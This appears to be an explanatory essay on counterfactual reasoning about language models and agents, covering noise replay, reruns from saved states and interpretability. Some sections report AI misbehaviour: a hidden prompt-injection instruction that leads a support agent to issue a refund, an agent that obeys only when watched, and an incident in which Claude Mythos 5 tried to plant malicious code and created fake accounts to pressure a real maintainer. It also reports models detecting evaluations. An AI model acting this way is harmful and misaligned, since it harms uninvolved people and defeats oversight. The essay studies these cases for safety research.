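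They also had Llama invent census records and examined how each person's income would have differed if that person had been the other sex. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen, although the men and women in the original records had the same median income. Redrawing each record many times with the sex changed would give the same average effect on income without individual counterfactuals. Replaying the noise removes much of the random variation from the comparison, so fewer records are needed, but only the claim about a particular record depends on the choice of sampler.

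In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) start with text whose noise nobody saved and work backwards from the tokens to noise that could have produced them, which is Pearl's abduction step. In terms of the race, they draw a time for the winning token and then a later time for each of the others. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the method gives a range of possible counterfactual texts, each with some probability.

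They used it to study changes to a model's weights. One edit was meant to make GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, place the Louvre in Rome, and another to make it place koalas in New Zealand. The researchers took 500 texts that the unedited model had written from the openings of Wikipedia sentences and computed what the edited model would have written with the same noise. The texts had nothing to do with museums or koalas, yet they changed by 10–15%, measured by the number of text changes needed to turn one version into the other. Among 75 texts that did place the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Some versions also changed other details, including one that moved the museum's founding from 1308 to 1108 and named a pope as its founder.

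Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of noise with a theorem about a model of human choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, a chooser gives each option a fixed score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, and takes the option with the highest total. If there are more than two options and the scores are a language model's own, only Gumbel noise reproduces the probabilities that the language model assigns. Gumbel-max is therefore the only candidate of Thurstone's type, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the software behind a given text is of that type. Ravfogel and colleagues call their use of Thurstone an appeal to precedent, and they note that later work found other mechanisms that also satisfy stability.

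Some applications don't need the counterfactual to be true of the original run. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a system that rewrites student work to merit a different score. The system recovers noise for the original text, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise, so that the new version stays close to the old one. Similarity is the goal here, so achieving it is enough to justify the choice of sampler.

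### Should we hold tokens fixed, or actions?

Replaying noise token by token can give strange results for agents. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text adventure that meets a bear and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). The agent chooses 2. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle instead, and option 2 is now to face the lion, while the other two options are cautious. The Gumbel-max noise that produced "2" the first time favours "2" again, so replaying it makes the agent more likely to face the lion, even though its original choice was cautious.

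One proposal is to hold fixed the kind of action instead of the token. The investigator chooses a description that makes sense in both the actual situation and the new one, such as whether the action is cautious. If the agent acted cautiously, the method infers the noise from that and works out how likely a cautious action is in the new situation given that noise. It then picks among the actions that fit. The method requires only samples of the model's output, so outsiders can use it on a model whose weights they can't see.

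In one test, the researchers altered GPT-2 XL's internal activity to make biographies of men read like biographies of women, and computed counterfactual versions of 250 biographies. The person's most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with token-level noise, but in only 4% when profession was the description to preserve. In a similar test on the emotions expressed in online comments, the rates were 32% and 2%.

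These results show that the method preserves what the investigator asks it to preserve. They do not show whether the resulting biographies are the ones the model would have written. The choice of description also affects the answer. If we described the agent's actions by whether it stays where it is, hiding and running would no longer count as the same kind of action. Pona and colleagues accept that finding a good description can be difficult, and the same difficulty arises with high-level variables such as an agent's goals.

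The two approaches answer different questions. If the deployed software used Gumbel-max sampling and its noise favoured "2", then the run would have been more likely to face the lion, even if that tells us little about the agent's character. Whether the agent was cautious depends on what the model tends to do, and arbitrary numbering shouldn't affect the answer.

### The case for a fresh draw

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, thinks that replaying noise rests on a mistake about what a language model is. Developers design a model to produce a probability for each token and then pick one at random. On this idealised reading, the pick is a chance event with no hidden noise behind it, so there is no noise to hold fixed. Under another prompt, the model might then have written anything it might write if we gave it that prompt now. In the three-token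 example, the chance of C is 0.4.

Beckers proves this in a framework that assigns each variable a probability distribution given its causes, instead of a function of its causes and noise. In this framework, an observation shows only what followed from the actual causes. Every token a model writes depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt changes every token's causes, and the original output is no evidence of what the model would have written. All three layers of Pearl's hierarchy then give the same numbers. This doesn't contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which assumes that functions and noise determine every outcome.

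Suppose every run of the watched agent has the same prompt apart from the notice, and the agent obeys 90% of the time with the notice and 60% without it. For a watched run that disobeyed, tests left the chance that it would have obeyed unwatched anywhere between 0% and 100%. On Beckers's reading, that chance is 60%. The share of runs that obey only when watched is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, which lies inside the earlier bounds of 30% to 40%. An investigator could calculate both figures from ordinary tests, without the weights.

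The alternative, which Beckers calls the literal reading, starts from the fact that computers are deterministic. They compute their "random" numbers from a seed, which might be the current time. Beckers objects that the answer to a counterfactual question then depends on irrelevant details. Given a different prompt, a model could have written something quite different on Tuesday than it would have written on Wednesday.

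Beckers says that Chatzi, Ravfogel and their colleagues adopt neither reading. They include the sampler in the causal model, as a literalist would, but they also feel free to replace it with a more convenient one, as if it were not part of the system. Beckers concludes that stability is a bias towards outputs that resemble the original, which is useful for some purposes but not others. For example, someone trying to explain an output may look for a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different output, and a bias towards similar outputs makes such changes harder to find.

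One reply is that sensitivity to details doesn't make a counterfactual false. In the earlier example of the coin that landed tails, guessing tails would have won $10,000, although the coin would probably have landed differently on another day. Pearl's procedure holds the seed fixed for the same reason it holds the coin fixed. If the software used a logged number to pick each token, there is a definite fact about which token it would have picked with the same number and different probabilities.

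The idealised reading also has an awkward consequence. Beckers considers a model that picked option 1 from 1,000 equally likely options, and a change to the input that leaves them equally likely. With a fresh draw, the chance that the model would have picked option 1 after the change is one in a thousand. If stability is assumed, it would certainly have picked option 1. People who think a change that doesn't affect the probabilities shouldn't affect the outcome will prefer the answer from stability, while people who think only chance produced the original pick will accept the answer from the fresh draw. No experiment on the model's outputs can decide between the two answers.

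Whether we redraw or replay the sampling noise also affects how we can explain a difference between outputs. If we redraw it, two outputs can differ even when the change in the prompt was irrelevant, so we need many outputs from each prompt before we can attribute a difference to the change. Any difference that appears when we replay the same noise must come from the change. A bias towards similar outputs makes dissimilar ones harder to find but more informative.

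The objection to replacing the sampler is much stronger when investigators infer Gumbel noise for text that another sampler produced. If developers instead use Gumbel-max sampling from the start and log the random number generator's state, they can replay the noise that produced the text, and the Gumbel-max model literally describes the system.

Even so, Beckers has identified a serious problem with using these counterfactuals to assign responsibility. By reordering the vocabulary, a developer could cut the probability that the model would have picked C from two thirds to zero, without changing how the model behaves in any test or future use. A verdict on whether a safeguard would have prevented an accident should not depend on the order of the vocabulary.

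Beckers also offers a way to get stability without noise. We take the probabilities under the new prompt, exclude the tokens that stability forbids, and rescale the rest. In a three-option example, Beckers shows that Gumbel-max sampling gives one option a 65% chance where the plain probabilities give 60%, and argues that nothing in the observation justifies the extra 5 points. Excluding options directly avoids this, but it has a flaw that Gumbel-max sampling does not. In our example, excluding A leaves B and C with 0.3 and 0.4, so a run that picked B would have picked C with a probability of 4/7, or 57%. By the same rule, a run that picked A would have picked C 40% of the time, and a run that picked C would always have done so again. Averaged over all runs, this comes to

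0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/7 + 0.2 × 1 = 57%

But the model picks C only 40% of the time under the changed prompt. Pona and colleagues require that counterfactuals for individual cases average out to the result of the intervention, and they prove that their method meets this requirement. Any model with fixed noise meets it automatically, as does the plain fresh draw. The version with exclusions doesn't, so although it may be useful for generating similar text, it can't describe what all the runs would have done.

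### Dawid's objection

This dispute rests on an older one about whether such questions have answers. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals*, argued that because nobody can observe what would have happened, nobody can check the assumptions people make about it, even though their conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Dawid called counterfactuals "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for working out the likely effects of an action.

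*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) restates the philosophical part of the objection, that potential outcomes such as Y_0 and Y_1 make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine everything that follows. Even then, people lack the information to use that fact, and outside events after the treatment can still affect the result. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid denies that the future is determined, particularly where one's own actions may affect it. He also distinguishes counterfactuals from hypotheticals, which are forecasts of what will happen if somebody does something. Choosing whether to put the notice in tomorrow's prompts requires only a hypothetical.

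The disagreement is partly about a logical principle called conditional excluded middle. For the watched agent, it implies that either this run would have obeyed without the notice or it would not have. Holding the sampler's noise fixed guarantees this. On the view that the noise would be drawn afresh, neither statement need be true, and we can say at most that the run might have obeyed, with a certain probability. Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, first defends the principle on the grounds that a very successful theory of causal inference relies on it, then challenges that defence with an updated version of the theory.

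Two replies to Dawid accept part of his argument. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees that no data could refute a claim about how Y_0 and Y_1 are related in the same unit, but notes that data can refute claims about each separately, such as the claim that 90% of runs would obey if watched. Beckers's companion paper, *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), accepts Dawid's criticism of Pearl's theory and uses it to build a different theory of counterfactuals rather than abandon them. Dawid has also found counterfactuals hard to avoid, and says in the interview that this "annoys me".

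Dawid doubted that a patient's response to an untaken drug exists. This objection largely does not apply to a language model with a logged sampler, because the sampler is a small deterministic system that engineers built, and its complete state can be on file. Anyone can run it with and without the notice on the same noise, as often as they like, and observe both Y_0 and Y_1, so the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise. The remaining doubt is whether the answer matters, since it depends on a detail of the software that the developers could have chosen differently.

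### What each kind of access settles

The three-token example shows what developers gain from each further piece of information. The table assumes that the sampler used inverse-CDF sampling in the order A, B, C.

| What the developers have | What they can say about the pick under the changed prompt | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and settings | A new run would pick C 40% of the time | The chance that this run would have picked C could be anything from 0% to 100% |
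| The sampler code as well | This run would have picked C with a probability of 2/3 | Whether it is one of the two thirds |
| The logged random number as well | C if the number was 0.72, B if it was 0.55 | Nothing about this pick |

The first row is enough for any forecast of what the model will write in response to a given text, and at temperature zero it is enough for the counterfactual too. The third row is available only if someone arranged in advance to save the generator's state, which most systems otherwise discard. The log must also include the temperature, any rule that excludes improbable tokens, and the exact version of the weights. The prompt must not affect the seed. If the software sets the seed from the clock and a longer prompt delays the start, changing the prompt would also have changed the noise.

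All of this concerns text that the model writes by itself. An agent also sends messages, runs programs and reads what comes back. If the watched agent had written a different email to a customer, its context would then have included a different reply, and neither the weights nor the seed determines what the customer would have written. Dawid's objection applies to the customer just as it did to patients. Developers can sometimes rerun whole trajectories, because a calculator returns the same result for the same input and a program in an isolated environment can be restarted from a saved state. But a live website may have changed since the original run, and nobody recorded how it would have responded to a request that it never received.

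*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) handles this by adding the environment to the causal model. It asks what report an AI controller would have given its user if the user had worded the instruction differently. The controller's tokens come from Gumbel-max sampling, but the environment's response comes from a separate function with its own noise, so the counterfactual report is only as accurate as the model of the environment.

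Oberst and Sontag's own experiment shows how badly such a model can mislead. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, under a policy that treated them well. From the records they learned a model of how patients respond, deliberately leaving out blood glucose and diabetes, and used it to derive a new treatment policy. Two standard evaluation methods and the Gumbel-max counterfactuals all estimated that the new policy would do better than the old one, but new simulated patients did much worse under it. About 10% of the original patients died but, according to the counterfactuals, would most likely have lived under the new policy.

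The mistake came from the model of the patients, which had learned that people with three normal vital signs usually go home once treatment stops. In one of these cases, the patient was discharged in all five counterfactual versions, because the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag recommend using counterfactuals to find such cases so a doctor can check them against the patient's chart.

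## What does rerunning an AI from a saved state reveal?

A doctor who has treated a patient cannot go back and see how the same patient would have done without treatment. Developers can come much closer to this with an AI agent, because they can save its state partway through a task, copy it, change one thing and let each copy continue. What they learn about the original run depends on how much of its randomness the copies share.

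### Experiments that sample counterfactuals

Some experiments produce counterfactual data without copying anything. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) build on counterfactual realizability, an idea they introduced in 2025. A distribution is realizable if experimenters can sample from it directly, using the physical actions available to them. They can sample observational distributions by watching a system, and interventional ones by randomising a variable. A third action, counterfactual randomisation, feeds a random value to some of the mechanisms that respond to a variable while leaving the variable's real value unchanged.

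In one example, an AI system issues speeding tickets from traffic footage, and an auditor wants to know whether a car's colour directly affects the system's decisions. Colour might also affect speed, because other drivers react to a red car, and unrecorded obstacles on the road might affect both the speed and the decision. If the auditor gave drivers cars of random colours, the results would mix the effect of colour on speed with its direct effect on the decision. The auditor can instead recolour the cars in the footage. Each car then keeps the speed it had with its real colour, x', but appears in the footage in another colour, x. If Z is the speed and Y the decision, this samples Y_{x, Z_x'}, a nested counterfactual that combines two colours for one car. Ordinary experiments cannot identify it here.

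Developers can do something similar with the watched agent. They record whether the operators chose to include the notice, then randomly decide again whether to include it before the agent reads the prompt. This samples Y_x together with the operators' original choice X, so it shows directly how the agent would have behaved unwatched in the runs that operators wanted to watch. This method works with any number of kinds of notice, while the earlier subtraction method fails with three.

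Swapping still can't show both Y_1 and Y_0 for the same run, because the agent would have to make its decision twice. It therefore can't distinguish the no-effect model from the reversal model, since under both the agent obeys in half of the runs, whatever the operators chose and whatever the agent read.

Raghavan and Bareinboim's 2026 paper gives an algorithm that takes a causal graph, a counterfactual question and a list of available experiments, including counterfactual ones. It returns a formula for the answer whenever one exists. Earlier algorithms, such as Shpitser and Pearl's, accepted only observational and interventional data. The paper also proves that if we assume nothing about the form of the functions, data from counterfactual experiments can identify a counterfactual exactly when experimenters could in principle sample it directly. Analysis can therefore replace a difficult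 experiment, but if no experiment could sample a counterfactual even in principle, the extra data can only tighten the bounds on it.

### What copying adds

These results assume that each unit goes through each mechanism once. Copying a run removes that restriction if the copy includes the noise. We can then tell the two coin models apart by restarting a single copied run with the same coin but without the notice. The agent does what it did before under the no-effect model and the opposite under the reversal model.

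This doesn't contradict the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because running the same noise under two conditions yields data from the counterfactual layer itself.

A copy that starts from the saved state but draws new noise is a different unit with the same history. It can show a lot about what tends to happen from that state on, but not what the original run would have done.

### New randomness or the same randomness?

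Suppose an agent has failed a task, and its developers suspect one step. They restore the state just before that step and let the agent continue 100 times with new random draws. It fails 70 times. They then alter the step, perhaps by correcting a figure that the agent misread, and let the agent continue another 100 times. It fails only 20 times.

These reruns estimate the interventional probability P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), s), where Y = 1 now means failure, A is the step and s is the saved state. This probability is more specific than the result of an ordinary test because every rerun shares the history that led to s.

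The alteration lowers the failure rate by 50 percentage points. But would it have prevented the failure that actually happened? Imagine 100 equally likely sets of random draws, and what each would produce with and without the alteration. The developers' results fit both of these columns:

| What a set of draws produces | Fewest failures prevented | Most failures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Failure either way | 20 | 0 |
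| Failure only without the alteration | 50 | 70 |
| Failure only with the alteration | 0 | 20 |
| Success either way | 30 | 10 |

The original run failed, so its draws were among the 70 sets that fail without the alteration. The alteration would have prevented failure in 50 of these sets in the first column and in all 70 in the second. The probability that it would have prevented this failure is therefore between 71% and 100%. If the draws would have been new ones, as Beckers holds, the probability is 80%. With 100 reruns of each kind, sampling error also means that the true lower limit could be anywhere from about 57% to 81%.

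If the developers logged the random draws, they need only one more rerun, with the step altered and the draws unchanged. That rerun shows what the original run would have done with the altered step, given the sampler it used. If they know the sampler but didn't log the draws, they can run each of 100 new sets of draws with and without the alteration. If 70 sets fail without it and 60 of those succeed with it, the probability that the original run, which failed, would have succeeded with the alteration is about 86%.

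Matching the random draws is harder for an agent than for a model that only writes text. If the altered run makes one more tool call than the original, every later draw from a shared random stream may go to a different event. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes matched draws as hard to achieve once the contexts diverge, and uses new draws instead.

### Which step caused the failure?

In one of Shah's examples, a customer-support agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the decision made in the step before. Language models are bad at identifying the step that caused a failure by reading the transcript. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on a benchmark for this task.

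Shah's program instead keeps all the earlier steps, has the same model generate one step again, and runs the task to its end many times. It can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on. If regenerating a step makes failure much less likely, the outcome was not yet settled when the agent took that step.

But redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so a harmless first step can appear to matter because the agent gets a second chance to avoid the real mistake. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the last step where redrawing has a statistically detectable effect. Rerunning from a later step no longer prevents the failure.

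This rule makes sense, but its result depends on the number of reruns. If redrawing some late step rescues 2% of runs, the effect usually won't show up in 20 reruns but will in several thousand. With more reruns, the rule therefore places the point of commitment later, even though the agent has not changed.

Some tasks fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each of these mistaken steps goes wrong again 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing either step alone prevents the failure 70% of the time. The two effects add up to 140%, but redrawing both steps prevents the failure only 91% of the time. Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over every combination of keeping or redrawing the other steps. In an artificial system with this structure, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and about zero to a third, which is close to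 the correct even split of 0.91 between the two.

Shah tested the method's accuracy only on small artificial systems where the right answer was known in advance. Because every rerun uses new random draws, the method measures how much a step affects the chance of failure from a given state. It can only put bounds on the probability that a different choice at that step would have prevented the recorded failure.

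### Reruns with a placebo

An agent that tries again sometimes succeeds by luck, so someone who changes a step, reruns the agent once and sees it succeed may overestimate the effect of the change. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a "placebo", a rerun from the same state with the agent's original action.

In one experiment, AI agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock in a simulated online shop, using tools that always give the same result for the same input. A second model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the state before that step and checks that every earlier tool result matches the original run. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement action and five times from its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

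To keep only persistent failures, Canale and Soulis discarded any failed run that succeeded in more than one of five unchanged reruns. The remaining 62 failures had an average success rate of 3.5% when rerun unchanged. Grok 4.7, the best scorer among 13 models, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to support a ranking. There were five failures that no model could repair.

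Choosing persistent failures also narrows the bounds on the counterfactual. Suppose a failure recurs in 96.5% of unchanged reruns, and a repair makes the agent succeed in 55%. The probability that the repair would have prevented the original failure is then between 53% and 57%, compared with 71% to 100% in the earlier example. But five reruns are too few to establish such rates for a single failure, because an agent that fails all five could still have a true success rate as high as 45%. Choosing persistent failures also excludes those that were largely due to bad luck, for which the counterfactual is hardest to determine.

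A repair found with hindsight also doesn't show that a supervisor would have found it in time. In a second experiment, models watched 87 runs live and could replace one action before it took effect. Some of the runs were successful, and the models did not know how each would end. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. To show that a monitor would have prevented an accident, researchers therefore need to rerun the system with the monitor in place and give it only the information it would have had at the time.

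### Is the restored state really the same?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose a standard for claims that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. Researchers should freeze the agent's state, change only the part of the history they blame, and let the agent continue. They should also measure and report how faithfully the restored state reproduces the original.

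One of their own studies shows why labelling transcripts isn't enough. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful ones arrived through the responses of online services. That figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, since 84.6% of the labelled task pairs used the same route, so it is little evidence that the route is unusually dangerous.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest changing an agent's history by correcting an error in it, inserting one, attributing the same text to a different speaker, or replacing that text with neutral text of the same length. None of these changes affects the outside world. If the agent misread an order and refunded the wrong customer, deleting the misreading from its record doesn't return the money. The rerun would start with the misreading gone but the refund already made, a combination that might never have occurred. To find out what would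 have happened without the mistake, researchers have to restart from a state saved before it.

One experiment tested whether identical snapshots lead to identical continuations. It used 24 saved states of an environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed sequence of actions in place of the language model. The snapshots matched exactly, and five copies restored from each one always continued identically. Yet the copies diverged from the live run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers. All the copies started from the same wrong position, so comparing them with one another could not reveal the error. Restoring the right position removed every difference.

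The final grade never differed in these tests, so checking only the outcomes would also have missed the problem. A wrong position in the random stream invalidates a claim about what one particular run would have done, but it makes no difference to an average over new draws, as long as the draws have the same distribution.

Hidden state can also include more than a random stream. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failures from a set of old runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code 284 times in total, without calling a language model. With the original software's declared settings, 42 of the 71 replays reproduced the printed outputs, the databases and the test results. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68.

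Most of the 26 additional matches involved trivial differences in the text, such as when a login token would expire. When Liu and Lu compared only databases and test results, the gap shrank to four. But a live agent reads that text and might react to it, so a difference that is trivial for recorded code might matter for a model.

Reconstructions that matched in everything visible sometimes still behaved differently afterward. In one case, two reconstructions had the same outputs, test results and database contents but different positions in the random number stream. The same password reset request then produced the same reply in both but stored different data. A difference in login tokens mattered more. One reconstruction had issued a new token at every login, while the other had kept reusing one. After the agent logged out, an earlier token still worked in the first and could add a song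 to a playlist, but the second rejected it.

Canale and Soulis avoid much of this because they built their simulated shop so that its whole state fits in one data structure. Developers who want to rerun agents after an accident could design their tools the same way, but they can't easily add this property to somebody else's website.

A model rerun from a saved state may not repeat its choices. Even at temperature zero, a model's output on a shared server can vary, because rounding in its calculations depends on how many requests the server processes together. Some current models don't let users set the temperature. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replayed exactly. Outsiders testing a commercial model can therefore often get a distribution of new continuations but not an exact copy of the original.

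### People in the loop

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", kept all the user's messages and let the model write the rest again. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7% had at least one reply whose replacement improved the result.

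That percentage partly reflects repeated attempts, since there were about six replacements per conversation and any could succeed by luck. Li and colleagues therefore also replayed some conversations without edits. On that subset, which covered one model, editing improved results more than replaying alone did.

The user's messages were the same in every replay. Real users would have responded to the changed reply and might never have typed the correction that appears two messages later. Li and colleagues say that their results do not include these effects.

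### Rerunning the July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine test of AI agents' hacking skills. The institute deliberately ran such tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model treated its targets as characters in the exercise.

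The institute then asked whether better information would have stopped the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues worked from the transcript up to just before the model submitted its code, without restoring the original machine. They had the model's usual software compress this transcript into a summary of the work so far. Long-running agents often continue from such summaries when they run out of space for text. The researchers then edited the summary and let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the results of the first model's actions, using the original transcripts where it could, so nothing reached the internet.

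The researchers made up to 16 edits. Some removed details that the model had wrongly taken as signs of a staged target, while others stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the attack would have real consequences. For each model, the researchers ran 25 continuations at every even number of edits from zero to 16, for a total of 225.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But the attack rate stayed the same as the edits accumulated, and with all 16 in place the model continued the attack in all 25 reruns. A rerun counted as continuing if the model prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action. When the researchers added a section that told the model not to attack and to undo what it had already done, the number of attacks fell to three out of 25.

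The reruns used new random draws, but their results are so close to all or nothing that they leave little doubt about a single run. If the reconstruction is faithful, the 16 edits would have had at most about a 13% chance of preventing the original attack, even allowing for the small number of reruns. Adding the explicit prohibition would have had about an 88% chance of preventing it, with a range of 69% to 97% after the same allowance.

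The reconstruction differed from the original in at least two ways. First, the model's own summary had called real people "personas", and the researchers replaced such wording in every rerun, including those with none of the 16 edits, so they had no exact equivalent of Canale and Soulis's placebo. The change in wording probably matters little here, because the original gave the model more reason to attack. Second, the tools were simulated. This is a bigger worry, because the real maintainer and the real internet might have responded in ways that changed what the model did next.

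The starting point also limits the conclusions. When the reruns begin, the model has spent a long time on this plan and has made contact with the project. Only nine of the 43 original Mythos 5 runs went beyond the exercise's scope, so an attack was far from inevitable at the outset. A clear statement of scope in the first instructions might have worked even though a correction in the summary did not. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would often put such rules in the instructions rather than in a summary. Testing that would require restarting the exercise from the beginning. The rate of misconduct is lower from there, which would also make the bounds on any single run much wider.

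Reruns can also show how a model's answers change during a task. In the 25 continuations with all the edits, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of its attack. The longer the attack had gone on, the more often the model answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Another model, which saw only the tools' results, judged that they pointed against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a link in one. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue with its task, but say they lack the information about its training needed to confirm the cause.

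### Models that notice the reconstruction

A rerun can reproduce the transcript perfectly and still mislead if the model recognises it as a reconstruction. In 9% of its reruns, Mythos 5 considered whether its tools' results were simulated. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it suspected this far more often. In a separate set of 100 invented hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated.

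Evaluation awareness also makes the most reassuring result harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 took over from the same point in the transcript 225 times and never continued the attack. If the reconstruction were indistinguishable from the real incident, its attack rate there would be below about 1.3% with 95% confidence, averaged over the different numbers of edits. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.5 at that moment would then almost certainly have stopped the attack. But Opus 5.5 more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment, and models that suspected this generally did not attack. The reruns therefore can't show how it would have behaved in the original exercise, where nobody was testing alignment.

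## Can interpretability or the model's own account supply the missing causal model?

Suppose an investigator says the watched agent stopped only because it believed somebody was watching. Rerunning the agent without the notice doesn't test this, because the agent might still suspect that somebody is watching. The investigator needs a causal model that includes this belief as a variable.

The weights are a complete causal model of the network, but their variables are billions of numbers, and none is labelled "believes it is watched". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that in one sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but that these facts don't help people understand its behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find simpler algorithms inside networks. An easier option is to ask the model why it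 acted as it did.

### When does a simple algorithm describe a network?

Suppose the agent runs at temperature zero, so that each prompt has one outcome, and a researcher proposes that it follows this algorithm:

- W = 1 if the agent believes it is watched, which it does when the notice is present.
- D = 1 if the task is long.
- Y = 1, meaning that the agent stops, if W = 1 or D = 0.

Tests could confirm that the agent stops in the right cases, but a network might behave this way without representing W at all. Causal abstraction therefore also requires the algorithm and the network to respond in the same way to changes in their internal variables. An alignment gives each variable in the algorithm its own part of the network's internal activity, and translates each pattern of activity there into a value of the variable. Let τ translate the state of the whole network, and let ω translate an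 intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i under consideration,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, copy part of its internal state from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. The table compares what should happen if the copied state holds W with what should happen if it holds the agent's final decision.

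| Base run | Source run | Result if the state holds W | Result if it holds the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, long task: stops | No notice, short task: stops | Carries on | Stops |
| No notice, long task: carries on | Notice, short task: stops | Stops | Stops |
| No notice, short task: stops | Notice, long task: stops | Stops | Stops |
| Notice, short task: stops | No notice, long task: carries on | Stops | Carries on |

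In the first row, which is the most striking test, both original runs stop, one because of the notice and the other because the task is short. Copying W = 0 into the first run should make the agent believe nobody is watching while its task stays long, so it should carry on.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs for which the network does what the algorithm predicts. *PLOT* (2026) describes the result of each swap as a counterfactual specific to the base run, because the prompt stays the same and only one internal variable changes. If the copied state is the belief, the swap in the first row answers the investigator's question about that run.

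But the state might only register that the word "watching" appears in the prompt. Researchers could check this with source prompts that say nobody is watching, or with prompts in which the agent learns about the observer from an email.

Finding the right state is difficult because networks often spread a concept over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger and others developed distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the network's internal activity, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates and rotates everything back. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits later work with making the method practical for large language models.

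### What a successful abstraction would provide

If the algorithm held for every relevant prompt, developers could replace billions of weights with three equations whose variables match the safety claim. For a watched run on a long task, they would set W to 0, keep D at 1 and conclude that the agent would have carried on. They could also predict its behaviour in some untested situations, such as a long task on which the agent was sure it was alone.

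That answer depends on the assumption that the algorithm still describes the network in the new situation. *PLOT* points out that high accuracy supports the algorithm on the pairs researchers tested but doesn't establish an exact abstraction. The theory of Geiger and colleagues also leaves out probability, so for an agent that samples its text, the developers would still need to know the sampler's noise to say what one run would have done.

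### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every part of it that connects inputs to outputs.

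They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Working in the other direction, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions matched them perfectly. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

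In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

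Some of these explanations conflict only about where in the network an algorithm is, which may not matter to an investigator, but others describe different algorithms. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether only the first input is on or only the second is. Only the first method has a variable for "at least one input is on", so only that description directly implies what would have happened if the network had failed to detect this.

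In the two coin models, the investigator was uncertain because they lacked a fact about how the agent worked. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight and could run any intervention they liked, each with a definite result, but this still left open which description to use. Suppose one good description of the watched agent contains a belief about being watched, and another contains an expectation that the operator will step in. Then the question of what the agent would have done without the belief may have no single answer.

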